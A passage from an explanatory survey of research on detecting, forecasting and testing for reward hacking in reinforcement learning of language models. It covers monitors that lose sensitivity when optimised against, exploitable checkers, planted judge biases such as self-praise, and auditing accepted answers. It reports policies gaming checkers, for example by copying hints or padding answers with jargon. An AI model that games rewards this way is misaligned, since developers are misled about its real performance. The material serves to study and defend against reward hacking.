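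*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a better result for probes. When the probe's output changed only the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs. When the researchers instead added the probe's output to the loss, so that each update directly adjusted the policy's weights to lower that output, hacking eventually broke out in all three. A more elaborate monitor added to the loss in the same way held off hacking for longer, and one version kept it near zero in two runs out of three. By step 720, however, every monitor used in this way had stopped detecting a set of known hacks at its original threshold, even in the runs where hacking was still rare.

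## How can a reward design be tested before it is trusted?

A reward can rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting it, just as a monitor can raise few alarms whether there are no hacks or it has stopped detecting them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning run in which the proxy reward climbed while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The answers gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. Accuracy began to fall early, dropping from 50% to 33% on a set of 84 questions between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 during those steps, so developers would not have detected the drop from it or from the reward.

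### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this is a general limit. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against a checker. Two worlds can have the same checker and the same starting policy, even if every answer the checker accepts is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same distribution of answers, scores and gradients. An alarm that uses only this record is no more likely to go off in the second world than in the first. Afrin and Shihab's proof about ensemble scores relies on the same kind of argument.

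The proof does not rule out testing a reward by reading the answers. This requires knowledge from outside the reward, such as a lawyer's knowledge of the law, which the checker's verdicts don't contain. A stronger model may have such knowledge too.

Moya and colleagues also work out when a rising reward hides a loss. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 25% to 50%. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of right answers has fallen from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

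$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the loss from a worsening mix of accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from more acceptances.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven tests in which each reward model chose the best of 16 answers.

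The benchmark score was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Among reward models built from a base model similar to the policy's, those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same final performance. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The researchers therefore recommend copying the recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model.

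Even a correlation of 0.87 guarantees little. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates how much someone could lose, in the worst case, by relying on a published correlation r to choose among K candidates. The correlation rules out the largest possible loss only if

$$1-r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

With 113 candidates, r has to be at least 0.987. This is a worst case, so a high scorer is still likely to be a better choice than a low one.

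A reward model's accuracy may not predict training results, for several reasons. One is that GRPO needs differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that was very accurate on a fixed set but gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its rewards more and trained the better policy, though the researchers inspected only eight groups per judge.

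Another reason is that the effect of an error depends on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Overrating an answer does almost no harm if the policy hardly ever writes it, although the answer has to be rarer the longer training lasts. Underrating a mediocre answer can help if the policy would otherwise settle on it and stop improving. When the researchers weighted a reward model's ranking mistakes by their expected harm, the scores usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

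### Scoring reward models by overoptimisation

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how they overoptimise. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned that difference into a number. They let 14 existing reward models choose among up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to both the proxy reward and the true reward, which here was accuracy. If g is the proxy curve and f the true one, the *degree of overoptimisation* is the area between them divided by the area under f:

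$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. If the proxy curve lies 0.2 above a true curve that averages 0.4, γ is 0.5.

This number predicted results after PPO training fairly well, explaining more than 70% of the variation between reward models (r² above 0.7). It also predicted best-of-n results, which is less surprising because the researchers measured it using best-of-n.

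Measuring γ requires scoring over 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 benchmark designs to find one that could predict γ from fewer answers. The table shows six of these designs for one of the two policies.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | 3% |
| One, written by a person | One, from a random model | 25% |
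| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | 92% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% |

The original RewardBench used the design in the top row for mathematics. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often tell right from wrong by length or style. Using wrong answers from several models also worked far better than using one wrong answer in three styles.

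Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts γ. One design that explained almost 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. With only 14 reward models, this difference could be due to chance, but the warning is sensible because γ depends on how the researchers optimise.

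### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so nobody can say whether an alarm was late. Wang and colleagues solve this in CHERRL, the environment in which they plant biases in a rubric judge. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

A real judge gives only the total score J, so we can't see whether an increase comes from better answers, which raise r_true, or from hacking, which raises only B. CHERRL therefore uses two judges. One grades the answer normally, and its score stands in for true quality. The other checks for a single planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward when the feature is present. CHERRL dates the start of hacking to the step at which the gap between the full reward and the normal score has passed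 a threshold and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions, with one planted bias per run. The number in brackets in the table is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, instructions | Start of hacking, health |
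|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 (1.02) |
| Particular words | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |

On both sets of prompts, the policy exploited a feature sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. This is probably because training rewards the feature along with the good answers until it is common enough to spread by itself. Exposure, defined as a pattern's frequency multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate, doesn't account for this effect. But there are only six such runs, and rarity may explain part of the delay. The researchers suspect that rarity explains why two runs showed no hacking, and that hacking might have started in those runs with more training.

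A planted bias in the reward could do a lot of damage. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could date the start of hacking from the training logs, with the normal judge's scores removed. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut occurs and narrows down the date. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs. In the sixth, it was 82 steps late but still within the range of dates that other thresholds would give. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.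 Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

### Forecasting hacking from small runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before the full training run, when hacking will take over. They define this point as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers are hacks. They tested this on programming problems with a known loophole, such as letting the policy write its own test function.

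The simulator doesn't contain a language model. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a batch of outcomes B from these probabilities S and updates them roughly as

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The term α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β lets a hack on one prompt raise the chance of hacks on others. The simulator learns both terms from a few real runs.

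After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, SimHack forecast the onset of reward hacking in eight different training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error on the median onset was 11.3%. Running each set-up five times and taking the median gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot between identical runs. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85. How often the starting policy hacked was a poor predictor of onset, since some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach it.

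The researchers also used the forecasts to help choose the order of the training problems. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with four orders chosen this way than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking dominant sooner than many other orders did.

If hacking starts later, developers get more useful training before they have to stop, but the loophole remains. SimHack also needs a detector for the hack and reference runs in which it occurs, so it can't forecast a hack that would appear only in the larger model.

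### Attacking the checker first

Developers can test a rule-based checker without training a model. One way is *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to find bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated awkward answers to mathematics, programming and tool-use tasks, and ran each one through a faulty checker and a stricter one. An answer that only the faulty checker accepts is a possible exploit.

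Ray planted the faults, so the false positive rates of 56% to 87% are weak evidence about real checkers. The repairs are more informative. The faulty mathematics checker took the first number it found as the answer and accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero.

Ray also tested math-verify, a widely used checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All ten contained the right number but had no marked final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 right answers, though it might reject some right answers in a wider range of formats.

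A third program accepted none of 80 wrong answers because it had failed to read any of them. A false positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also knows how many answers the checker could read and how many correct ones it accepted. Fuzzing finds only the kinds of faults that someone thought to test for. Ray also didn't train a language model against any of these checkers.

### Auditing accepted answers

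During training, someone can check whether a sample of accepted answers is really correct. Moya and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their 0.5-billion-parameter policy had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

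The researchers then used audits to push the policy away from accepted wrong answers. They removed the part of that push that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The task suited this method, because copying the hint was a single trick and the audits were never wrong. Once audit results influence training, they are part of the reward, so a developer needs a separate set of audited answers to measure the result.

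### An order of tests for a combined reward

Together these studies support testing a combined reward in four steps, although none of them tried the whole sequence.

A developer would begin by testing each signal alone: fuzzing the checkers, testing reward models and judges on right and wrong answers from many models, and briefly training a small policy against each signal. Li and colleagues already use short solo runs to choose the main signal, and reading the answers from those runs would also show what each signal encourages. Testing signals separately can't reveal failures that come from combining them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, correctness and brevity were both accurate signals, but training on their sum still led the policy to guess.

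A combined reward needs its own training run, with the real combining rule and training algorithm, alongside a run on the best single signal. Planting a known bias in one signal, as CHERRL does, would show whether the other signals keep the policy from exploiting it. A larger policy may find exploits that don't appear in small runs, and short runs may end before late failures appear, as with the 30-billion-parameter model that did well for most of its run and then collapsed.

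Throughout training, the developer also has to track an outside measure that isn't used as a reward, such as an audit of sampled answers. If 3% of accepted answers are hacks, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, but the chance falls to about 10% if only 0.1% are hacks. If the outside measure is another judge, it may share the reward's errors, which is why Afrin and Shihab's audit requires two independent measures. Repeatedly using the outside measure to choose checkpoints also makes it an optimization target.

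Finally, the results should be broken down by kind of question. In the robotics experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), overall task success rose while one specific failure became more common. Yue and Vance's policies likewise stopped naming the capitals of former states, and the overall figures did not show it. A breakdown can still miss losses in categories that nobody thought to separate. Small categories also give noisy results, since a fall from 80% to 65% in a group of 20 questions is a difference of only three answers.
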